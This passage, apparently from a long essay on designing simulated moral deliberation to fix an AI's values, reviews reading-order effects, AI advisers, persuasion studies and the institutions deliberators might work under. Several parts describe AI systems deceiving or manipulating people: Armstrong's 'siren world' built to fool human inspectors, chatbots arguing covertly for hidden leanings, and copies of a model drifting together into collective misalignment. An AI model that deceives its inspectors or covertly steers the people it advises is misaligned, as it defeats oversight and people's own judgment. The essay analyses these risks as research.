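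These replies make informed deliberation look feasible, but they give up the claim that it has a unique result. Somebody must choose which versions of the person take part. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that if most of her possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection could let the insane versions control the deliberation. A commenter on Gwern's outline accepts that there is no unique answer and suggests that some lives may be neither better nor worse than each other, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. That position is sensible for a theory of well-being but awkward for deliberators who have to fill in a utility function.

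Even a person who could take everything in might have more than one reasonable response to it. Shemmer imagines a man whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self wants the actual self to convert too, and the actual self reasonably refuses. Shemmer suggests that such advice should count only if the informed self could in principle justify it to the actual self, or to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust. A designer could apply the same condition to a verdict. This would exclude some conversions, but if two sets of values both met the condition, the information in the library wouldn't determine which to choose.

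The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in another comment on Gwern's outline, asks why a person's responses need improving at all. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Likewise, a designer who thinks that the deliberators' conclusion makes something valuable can't defend a bigger library by saying it makes them more accurate. Her best answer is that people already want to act on the facts. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, wants to know which box the diamond is in because he wants the diamond. This answer justifies providing information that serves goals people already have, but not books that would give them new ones.

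### What to withhold

Any sensible designer would withhold some information from the deliberators. A manual for building AI, for example, could let a careless group create one that takes over their simulated world. But deliberators who know nothing about how AI works are poorly placed to say what an AI should do, so withholding the manual affects their verdict as well as their safety.

The designer can supply accurate descriptions of heroin addiction and leave out the drug. This rule is harder to apply to raising a child, which many parents say they couldn't have understood beforehand, and which permanently changes what they want. A designer who treats parenthood as a source of knowledge and addiction as a source of corruption may well be right, but she is making a value judgment and should present it as one.

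Dangerously persuasive arguments are the hardest to handle. If the designer removes an argument because it convinces people of something false about ethics, she assumes an answer that the deliberation is supposed to produce. She could instead remove arguments that persuade just as well with the opposite conclusion, since their power evidently doesn't come from the reasons in them. This rule would exclude a hypnotic speech but not a moving novel with a mistaken moral, because the novel's plot wouldn't make sense with the opposite moral. If she removes the novel anyway, she can at least list it in the catalogue and say why it is missing.

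### How reading order can decide between principles

Two deliberators with access to the same information can reach different conclusions if they start with different parts of it. A small invented model shows how. A deliberator is choosing between principle A, which puts the living first, and principle B, which counts everyone equally whenever they live. Each principle starts with a weight of 0. She will read four cases, and each produces an intuition with a strength of 1.5.

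Two of the cases are about poverty. In one, a clinic can treat a sick child today or invest the money and treat two children a century from now. Her intuition is to treat the child today, which fits A and conflicts with B. The other two are about the future. In one, a town can save a little money by burying waste that will poison people born a century later. Her intuition is that this would be wrong, which fits B and conflicts with A. The second case of each kind works the same way.

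She handles each case as follows:

1. If a principle with a weight above 1.5 conflicts with her intuition, she dismisses the intuition as a mistake and judges the case by the principle.
2. Otherwise, she accepts the intuition.
3. Any principle that fits every judgment she has made so far gains 1.

| Case | Poverty first | Weights (A, B) | Future first | Weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts the poverty intuition | 1, 0 | Accepts the future intuition | 0, 1 |
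| 2 | Accepts the poverty intuition | 2, 0 | Accepts the future intuition | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Dismisses the future intuition | 3, 0 | Dismisses the poverty intuition | 0, 3 |
| 4 | Dismisses the future intuition | 4, 0 | Dismisses the poverty intuition | 0, 4 |

Both readers read the same four cases and followed the same steps. Each now holds a principle that fits all her judgments, because she discarded the ones that didn't fit. Half of the support for that principle comes from cases in which she gave up her own judgment to follow it.

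Alternating the cases produces a third result. The first poverty case gives A a weight of 1, which is not enough to override the future intuition that comes next. Once she accepts that intuition, neither principle fits everything and neither gains more weight. She ends with all four intuitions intact and a good reason to look for a better principle.

Stronger intuitions would help only up to a point. If each intuition has strength s, a reader who starts with more than s cases on one side gives that side's principle enough weight to override the first case on the other side. More time won't necessarily help. If the reader who ended with A at 4 goes through the cases again, she will dismiss the future intuitions again. To avoid this, she would have to set the weights back to 0 and consider all four intuitions together.

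Real people are less mechanical than this model, and it is often reasonable to trust a principle that has survived many tests. The model only shows that order can matter even when no one is careless or missing a fact. Finding out whether order affects skilled people requires experiments.

### Order effects among professional philosophers

Until the early 2010s, experimenters had found order effects mainly in people without philosophical training. Defenders of philosophical intuition could reply that experts might do better, as Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by comparing philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Cushman and Greene (2011), writing while the study was still in preparation, reported about 280 philosophers, all with a master's degree or doctorate in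 philosophy.

Participants read pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, someone can stop the boxcar by pushing a man in front of it. Later in the questionnaire, participants were asked about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. This is a standard explanation of why pushing the man might be worse than flipping the switch.

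Philosophers who read Push first were more likely to rate the two actions the same, and less likely to endorse the doctrine of the double effect afterwards. The effect on endorsement was larger when the experimenters also arranged the order of a second pair of cases about moral luck, the question of whether someone deserves more blame when the same conduct happens to turn out worse. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that favoured it, and 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

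The small model fits this pattern if the intuition against pushing is strong and the intuition in favour of switching is weak. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn switching too, while people who had just approved of switching still condemned pushing and could use the doctrine to reconcile their two judgments. Schwitzgebel's interpretation is similar. He thinks the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgments, and they then chose a principle to justify those judgments.

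The 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to resist order effects. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the boxcar. The table gives the main results on order effects from both studies.

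| Study and group | Response | Push or Drop first | Switch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | Rated a Push-type case and a Switch-type case the same | 73% | 54% |
| 2012, philosophers | Endorsed the doctrine | 46% | 62% |
| 2015, all participants | Rated Push and Switch the same | 45% | 24% |
| 2015, all participants | Rated Drop and Switch the same | 70% | 46% |
| 2015, professors specializing in ethics | Rated the pair the same | 56% | 26% |
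| 2015, philosophers | Endorsed the doctrine | 62% | 59% |

The instructions roughly doubled the time people took, from a median of 49 seconds to 98 on the first boxcar case, but they didn't reduce the order effect. Expertise didn't reduce it either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them beforehand. Both groups shifted about as much as everyone else.

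The last row of the table, on the doctrine, is the most important for a simulated deliberation. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone who judges Switch differently after reading Push may have learned something from Push. The question about the doctrine avoids this problem because everybody had read every case before answering it. It is also closer to what a verdict would contain. But the 2012 effect on the doctrine did not appear in 2015, when only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original study, too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order changes people's principles is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgments of particular cases.

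The choice of cases did affect one principle in the 2015 study. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming one person to help several was morally better when done face to face than when done less personally. Among those who had read Push, only 22% did. Choosing one vivid example over another for the library may therefore change the deliberators' principles, even if the designer gets the order right.

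### From a minute to a thousand years

A 15-second pause is poor evidence about the effects of a thousand years of thought. The participants' careers are better evidence, because ethics professors had spent years on such questions, with colleagues to correct them, and still showed order effects. Ordinary professional reflection therefore doesn't reliably remove these effects, although nobody knows whether much longer or better organized reflection would.

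There are reasons to expect some improvement. The philosopher Regina Rini argues that someone who has settled a question should remember her answer. Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, would not change his view because a questionnaire mentioned a drowning child first. Schwitzgebel (2015) guesses that people who have published repeatedly on trolley problems would also be stable, though he has no data on them. The results are compatible with most philosophers being unaffected by this manipulation. Deliberators who have centuries to think could all become as practised as Singer.

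But a stable view may only reflect the order in which someone first met the cases. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects this is true of his profession's intuitions about one family of trolley cases. When he showed his students a case like Push before the others, most of those who gave an opinion judged it wrong to kill the one person in a related case, where philosophers might otherwise have accepted the killing. This was a show of hands in a lecture, so it is only suggestive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view.

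Horne and Livengood doubt that one questionnaire has any lasting effect on a philosopher. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks judgments that shift one way on Monday and another on Friday are still a poor foundation for a theory. In a simulation, the designer's choice of the first few books would be important if such effects last, while the choice of reading just before the final decision would be important if they fade quickly.

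She could also warn the deliberators about order effects. Schwitzgebel considered this for his own participants and could not predict the result. A warning might make them more careful or more anxious to be consistent, and he and Cushman suspect that this anxiety partly causes the effect. Even if the warning made the deliberators' answers stable, those answers might be wrong.

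## Tools and AI advisers

Besides the library, the designer can influence deliberators through the tools they have. Christiano's room has an unlimited computer, and Leake's kit of parts includes programs that search through possible worlds. Other writers add virtual reality, copies of oneself, mental upgrades and an AI to talk to. Any of these would help people think, but each makes some kinds of thinking much easier than others, and deliberators will probably do more of the kinds it makes easier.

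### A mansion by a lake

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on whether moral facts exist, describes the tools he would want for his own reflection and calls the result his favorite thinking environment. The person reflecting lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion on a lake, with a well-meaning superintelligent adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries not to push any of them. The adviser can set up virtual reality experiments in which she watches a copy of her younger self read Peter Singer after a blog on rationality instead of before it, or finds out how she would think if she had been born into a poorer family. She can also feel new kinds of emotion, talk to simulated historical figures and see where other people's reflection led them. Her copies write up what they learn, and if one learns something a report can't convey, she can hand that copy the final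 decision. The process ends when the adviser receives a precise statement of values, in any format.

This design leaves the person in charge of nearly everything, but Gloor doesn't think that makes it neutral. The person still has to decide which experiments to run, which upgrades to accept and when to start committing to a view. He argues that these decisions may be harder than the moral questions they are supposed to help with, because people have thought about cruelty and fairness all their lives but have no practice at planning a sequence of virtual-reality experiments.

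Many people devote themselves to a cause because they feel that something terrible is happening and they have to stop it. In the mansion, the outside world is paused, so there is nobody to lift out of poverty and no factory farm to close. Gloor expects reflection there to feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a novel. If he is right, the pleasant surroundings could weaken the case for helping the living first, simply because nobody nearby needs help.

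### What computers, simulations and copies make easy

An unlimited computer is most useful for questions that someone has already stated exactly. A deliberator could count how many people would live under each of a thousand plans for settling the galaxy. She would find it harder to count how many promises each plan breaks, because she would first have to define a promise. When she compares the plans, she may well give more weight to her exact population figures than to her vague impressions of loyalty. Today's language models can recognize a broken promise without being given a definition, so she could have one read every simulated history and keep a tally, but the tally would then depend on what that model classifies as a promise.

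Virtual reality makes it easy to learn what an experience is like. It is less useful for judging values that have nothing to do with how life feels. Someone who thinks it matters whether a friend's affection is real can't demonstrate this in a simulation, because a good enough fake would feel the same. A simulation also can't let anyone experience the value of a forest that nobody ever visits. Deliberators who rely heavily on virtual reality will therefore find it easier to argue for hedonism than against it.

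People deliberating in the simulation may also get stuck. In one pitfall Gloor lists, a person asks for an experiment on how pleasure trades off against pain, then spends centuries in pleasure simulations and forgets most of her ideals. A designer could prevent this with a time limit, but would have to decide how long someone can enjoy herself before she stops learning from it, and a hedonist might not accept the answer.

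A deliberator can use copies of herself to repeat her education under different conditions, which is the best available way to find out how much her views depend on accident. Copies are less useful for confirming that she is right. If 1,001 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if 1,001 identical copies read the same file under identical conditions, they will all give the same answer, and the chance that it is right is still 60%, however impressive their agreement sounds.

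The copies also have their own interests. Gloor notes that the people inside an experiment, including copies of the person who ordered it, may not want to cooperate. A copy who learns that she exists to find out what a lonely childhood does to someone's ethics could reasonably refuse. If the experimenter drops the copies who refuse, the only ones left will be those who accept being used for other people's purposes, and their views on being used this way are unlikely to be typical.

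If a deliberator is enhanced, the verdict may no longer express the original person's judgment. A deliberator with a better memory could hold a thousand cases in mind and notice contradictions that nobody sees today. Gloor's test is whether the original person would still trust the judgment of the person she would become. Small steps make this test easier to pass, because each version only has to approve the next one, but a hundred small steps could still produce someone the original would never have trusted.

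The designer also has to decide which abilities to enhance. Engineers can measure memory and speed of reasoning, so they would probably start there. Sympathy is harder to measure, and the right amount of it is a moral question. A group with much better reasoning and ordinary sympathy might be more willing to follow a long argument to a conclusion that feels monstrous. They might be right to do so, since some feelings are only prejudice. Still, the engineers would have changed the balance between argument and feeling because reasoning was easier to enhance.

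### Picking the most convincing of ten million arguments

Deliberators with enough computing power can generate ten million arguments, test them on simulated readers and keep the one that convinces the most readers. Bad arguments can also be convincing, so this is not a reliable way to find the truth.

Gloor gives two examples of what might turn up instead. One is a novel like *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's defence of capitalism, except that it persuades almost everybody. The other is a piece of candy so delicious that people would give up their other values to eat more of it. He treats the candy as a kind of argument because the change might feel, to the person eating it, like being convinced of a candy-based morality.

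An invented example shows why searching harder can make things worse. Suppose one argument in a hundred is sound and fairly convincing, one in a million is a trick that leads to a false conclusion but convinces readers better than any sound argument does, and the rest convince nobody.

| What the search returns | Chance that it is a trick |
|---|---|
| The most convincing of 100 arguments | 0.01% |
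| The most convincing of 10,000 | 1% |
| The most convincing of 1 million | 63% |
| The most convincing of 10 million | More than 99.99% |
| The first argument that is fairly convincing | 0.01% |

A bigger search is more likely to contain a misleading argument, and a rule that keeps the most convincing argument will pick the misleading one whenever it is there. This happens even though the computer is honest throughout and nobody has planted misleading arguments.

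The result depends on the assumption that rare, overwhelming tricks exist. An argument's power to convince might instead be the sum of its merit and its charm, with the two varying independently and by similar amounts, each following a bell curve. On average, half of the winner's lead over an ordinary argument would then be charm. The other half would be merit, so a bigger search would still find better arguments, and the deliberators would only need to remember that the winner is less good than it seems. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for moral arguments, or for minds that can be tested millions of times.

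Armstrong described the same problem for searches over worlds in 2014. He imagines an AI that wants to build a horrible world but has to get it past human inspectors. It designs a "siren world", which looks wonderful wherever the inspectors will look but is horrible everywhere else. If such worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the best-looking world could find one even if no AI had designed it to deceive. He also worries about "marketing worlds", which happen to have features that persuade people to choose them, whether or not they are good to live in.

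This is directly relevant to Leake's idea of having software sort through candidate worlds. Leake admits that the plan may be quite vulnerable to worlds containing "demons", programs that a search finds by accident and that pursue their own goals.

Armstrong advises searching less hard and accepting an argument that is good enough, as in the last row of the table. That row looks safe because sound arguments are ten thousand times as common as tricks. If they were equally common, the first fairly convincing argument would be a trick half the time. Stopping early also gives more influence to whoever decides where the search starts, for the same reason that reading order matters. A better precaution may be to run every search twice, once for each side of the question, and to distrust any argument if the other search finds an equally irresistible one against it.

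### The adviser's method

An AI adviser does a small search of this kind whenever someone asks it a question, because it has to choose a few of the thousands of true things it could say. Wei Dai's honest adviser, which overrated certain arguments and explained them too well, went wrong in making this choice.

Gloor asks for a value-neutral adviser but concedes that no adviser can be fully neutral. Philosophy requires some method, so the adviser must already be committed to one. It has to decide, for instance, how much a strong intuition counts against a simple principle. Suppose a deliberator asks whether to put the living first (verdict A) or count everyone equally whenever they live (verdict B). An adviser that favors simplicity may point out that B needs no special rule about dates of birth. An adviser that puts more trust in intuitions about particular cases may ask her to imagine walking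 past a sick child to deposit money for people in the twenty-second century. Neither adviser has told her what to value, and a designer could defend choosing either one without mentioning A or B.

An October 2026 experiment shows how much such a leaning can matter to experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand an advice programme for its members. The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know that anyone had given it a leaning.

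Analysts chose the AI agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Analysts who had already taken a side changed it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

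The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it favoured the opposite. In the main analysis, this effect fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the four earlier choices had already shaped much of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

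TecnoAndroid objects that someone who follows a sensible argument for a defensible option hasn't given up her independence. That is fair to each specialist individually, and the trial covered only one task, with agents the researchers had set up to take sides. But most of these specialists would have been just as satisfied with the other option if the coin had landed the other way. A simulated deliberation could have the same problem without a coin toss, because training will leave an adviser with leanings that nobody chose.

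### How well AI persuades

The coding agent's users had little reason to care about the methods it argued for. People defend their political opinions harder, but AI can change those too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

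The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

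The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Limiting the AI to human length and speed eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false.

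The length of the adviser's messages is therefore a moral setting as well as a technical one. If the adviser leans slightly towards B, it may persuade most of the deliberators with 300-word messages but far fewer with 50-word messages. Reviewers probably wouldn't ask about the word limit, and a designer could defend either number as convenient.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In experiments like these, participants have agreed to talk about politics with the AI. An AI adviser would have to work more gradually to influence people without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary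 chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the persuasion AI achieves in experiments also happens outside them.

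This should make a designer less worried about an adviser that slips propaganda into its answers. The chatbot pursued a fixed aim for eight weeks among people going about their ordinary lives, and it achieved almost nothing. That is evidence against the view that tiny slants must add up to a large effect.

The result may still not apply to a simulated deliberation. An economic policy may not come up often in everyday chats, while deliberators' job is to talk about values all day. They would ask the adviser for its best arguments, so most of their conversations would resemble the one that moved opinion by 21 points even though the persuasion was open.

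The effect of covert argument also depends on time, but it doesn't grow in proportion to it. Suppose covert argument adds 1 point every eight weeks, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades over the same period. The total then levels off at 1 divided by that share. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If that took ten months at a steady rate, about 30% faded every eight weeks. At that rate, the covert adviser's effect would level off at around 3 points, even after a thousand years. It would level off at 20 points if only 5% faded every eight weeks, and at 100 if 1% did.

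These figures combine two experiments that measured opinion differently, so they are only an illustration. They show that a long deliberation is dangerous mainly if influence fades slowly. Participants in both experiments went back to friends, newspapers and people who disagreed with them, which may partly explain why the effects were small or faded. Deliberators who hear from the same adviser every day would have less to counter its influence. But they would also have centuries to learn its habits, and might come to discount them.

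It may also matter that the participants already had an opinion on the policy. Covert influence looks much stronger when people have no prior opinion. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* describes a Princeton University experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where one title in five was secretly sponsored. An AI that promoted the sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, to 61%. Few people have settled views on how to count the interests of a mind that can be copied, or of someone who will live in a million years, so deliberators may be easier to sway on these questions than on a policy they already have an opinion about.

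An adviser can also change how sure people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they ever raised it. But confidence nearly doubled when Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave people hard questions with deliberately wrong hints from an AI. TecnoAndroid reports that the 3,132 participants became much less willing to answer "I don't know", and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI.

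The two findings are compatible if people lose confidence in opinions they already held and gain confidence in answers they have just been given. Over a long deliberation, the adviser's convictions would then gradually replace the originals' own, and the verdict might leave out "we don't know" even where it was the right answer.

### Restraining the adviser

A designer could tell the adviser to supply facts and leave the arguing to the deliberators. This would limit the adviser's influence less than it seems to, because Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI to persuade people by giving them information. A word limit would help more, although even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

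Slowing the adviser down also gives deliberators time to inspect its reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Reasons that arrive too fast to inspect are hard to classify as either. Deliberators with unlimited time could check every factual claim before reading the next message, but they would have no comparable way to check whether the adviser had given an intuition the right weight.

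Warnings have a mixed record. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with teaching people about AI. In the Princeton experiment, however, an explicit "sponsored" label reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only from 61% to 55.5%. A label such as "this adviser prefers simple theories" would be vaguer.

Several advisers with different methods would at least let the deliberators see where the method makes a difference. But some advisers might be more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven AI models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If a designer gave each model a different method, the deliberators might prefer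 Claude's method because Claude had argued for it. To check, the designer could have the models swap methods halfway through and see whether the deliberators' preference followed the method or the model.

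## Who deliberates together and under what institutions

Deliberators listen to one another as well as to their advisers. A designer could run one person alone, many copies of her, or a community of different people. Each option can be defended, because a person alone has nobody to impress, copies have good reason to trust each other, and a community can represent more of the originals. But the arguments would proceed differently in each case, and the verdicts might differ too.

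### One person alone

Gloor warns that years alone, even in his imagined lakeside mansion, could make someone so lonely and bored that she commits to values on impulse, just to finish deliberating. A commenter on Christiano's 2012 proposal imagined a worse case, in which kidnappers lock a person in a box and tell her to spend the rest of her life on an easy moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. She might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment would help, but it might distract her from the question or change her values.

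Solitude prevents conformity and status-seeking, since there is nobody to follow or outrank, but it also prevents dissent. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024), a study of citizens' forums, draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for persuading other people. On this theory, people thinking alone mostly collect reasons for what they already believe, and they reason better when they have to convince somebody who disagrees. A person who deliberated alone for a thousand years could therefore end up with many more reasons for the beliefs they started with.

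### Many copies of one person

Copies can keep each other company, and at first they have no grounds for ranking one another. This changes once they take different jobs, because the copy who allocates computing time or edits the shared notes has power over the rest. Copies who read different books can come to disagree. When one changes her mind, the others remember holding her old opinion and may treat the new one as a malfunction.

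The copies also have the same interests. Another commenter on Christiano's proposal worried that if people's values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve the simulations instead of the originals. A group made up of one person's copies would have no member to object on anyone else's behalf.

Experiments with language models suggest that copies deliberating together can give a different answer from the one the person would have given alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first judged the dilemmas alone, then discussed them for six rounds in a group of two or three copies of itself. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

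When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups than alone. For GPT-4.1, the change was statistically significant only in groups of three. Across all models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. When the harm was less direct, as in flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly.

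Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which people became more sensitive to consequences when they decided together. Some of the models instead became more willing to break rules, and groups of Llama 3.3 judged some actions with the worst overall results more favorably. A utilitarian might therefore welcome the human shift but distrust the models' shift.

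The number of copies can matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports on language models playing a simple coordination game. Interaction could strengthen a model's biases, override them or create new ones, and adding players had a non-linear effect. So a designer who tests institutions on three copies can't assume that three hundred will behave the same way.

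### A community of different people

A community of different people contains disagreement from the start, but its members also have reputations to protect. Someone who has published a theory of justice will find it harder to abandon in front of colleagues than alone. Gloor adds that a person's choice of companions is likely to influence her conclusions, because she will want their approval and may sympathize with the values of those she loves.

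The designer therefore has to decide who takes part, and in what role. Uppsala Speaks was a three-day forum on what a Swedish city should do about EU migrants begging in its streets. Its organizers selected residents by gender, age, education and attitudes, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects. In their planning notes, they also considered how to represent the beggars. The options they listed were video interviews, experts who would present the beggars' perspective, and including beggars as regular participants.

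All three are defensible, but a beggar who appears only in a recorded interview cannot answer someone who calls her lazy. Deliberators choosing an AI's values would face a harder version of this problem, since their decision would affect animals and people not yet born. Fish cannot take part at all, so the designer would have to decide whether someone should speak for them.

### What the first person sets up

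Christiano's design begins with one person, who would probably create a community around herself. The designer imposes no institutions, but she selects the person who will choose them.

A founder who used to be a judge might set up hearings with two opposing sides, while a scientist might prefer peer review. A founder who hates conflict might create only people who get along. Everyone who arrives later joins under the founder's rules and may need her permission to change them.

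One commenter in the 2012 discussion objected that the founder's early choices could make such a system chaotic, and that creating a world from nothing might change her character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. Another thought the job far too hard for one person, because she would have to organize her new colleagues to get work done while keeping their values and her own from drifting.

A sensible founder could reduce the danger by starting with a few people she trusts and delaying any permanent rules. The commenter who raised the problem of chaos also conceded that the result might be good enough. A designer who wrote the institutions herself would also be making early choices, and she would have less time and a less powerful computer.

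Still, leaving the choice to the founder doesn't remove the designer's influence, because a designer who knows that judges build courts can steer the outcome by picking a judge as founder. In the formula V = f(p, e, s), the institutions then depend on p, the people, rather than on e, the environment, because they follow from the founder's character. The definition of hidden influence holds p fixed, so it doesn't cover the choice of founder.

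### How long a founding majority lasts

Founders can also pass on their opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using groups of 50 copies of one language model. Each copy began with one of two opposing opinions. The researchers then repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it every other copy's opinion, and asked which opinion it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

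One formula fitted almost all the results:

chance that a copy picks opinion A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B. The pull of the majority is β, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Suppose that A and B are the two verdicts from earlier, priority for the living and equal weight for everyone, and that copies lean slightly towards A. With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula gives:

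| Share of the group that holds A | Chance that the next copy picks A |
|---|---|
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% |

An evenly divided group will tend towards A, in line with the copies' own leaning. If fewer than about 40% start with A, though, the pull of the majority outweighs that leaning and the group settles on B.

Something similar happened when copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by self-identified gender and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 copies started in favour of biological sex, some groups settled on self-identification and others on biological sex. When 45 did, virtually all groups stayed with biological sex. In another test, the researchers added 35 copies that never changed their answer and later removed them. The remaining copies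 kept the opinion they had adopted from those 35.

A strong enough leaning can overturn any founding majority. Gemma groups always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever their initial opinions. But De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a founding majority for the opinion the model leans against could persist on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Founders should therefore matter most on questions where people lean only mildly, which probably include many of the questions a designer would want a long deliberation to settle.

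The copies in this experiment saw each other's positions but not the reasons for them, and they remembered nothing between turns. Emulated people could argue and remember, so a minority with a good argument would have a better chance of persuading the majority. But its members would also have friends in the majority whom they didn't want to disappoint.

### Deliberation without competition

A designer might want to remove status-seeking altogether. In 2021 Christiano argued for separating deliberation from competition. He wrote that competition favours people and ideas that are good at winning, while deliberation should lead people to views they really believe. Under his proposal, AI systems would do the competing, earning money and keeping people safe while the people took their time to decide what they want. A simulated deliberation separates the two even further, because nobody inside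 it has to earn a living or defend a border.

Wei Dai, as Gloor reports, doubts that people would keep thinking well if their discussions were separated from competition for resources. Dai observes that the two are closely tied, because people argue partly to show that they are clever or loyal, which helps them find allies, jobs and partners. If AI takes care of all that, it isn't clear what would motivate them to argue well. Dai also suggests that Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in wealth. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random.

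Christiano shares some of this worry. He calls competition an important sanity check and finds it scary to lose it. But he sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad ideas. Dai replies that such evidence would be hard to find because nobody can see the far future. He adds that standards are visibly slipping now on both the left and the right. Dai guesses that bad deliberation will destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses about 20%, and thinks competition might save perhaps 5 percentage points of that.

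According to Gloor, reflection without rivals could be purer and more careful, but competition may keep people from adopting values they couldn't live by in ordinary circumstances. Without it, their values might become more extreme.

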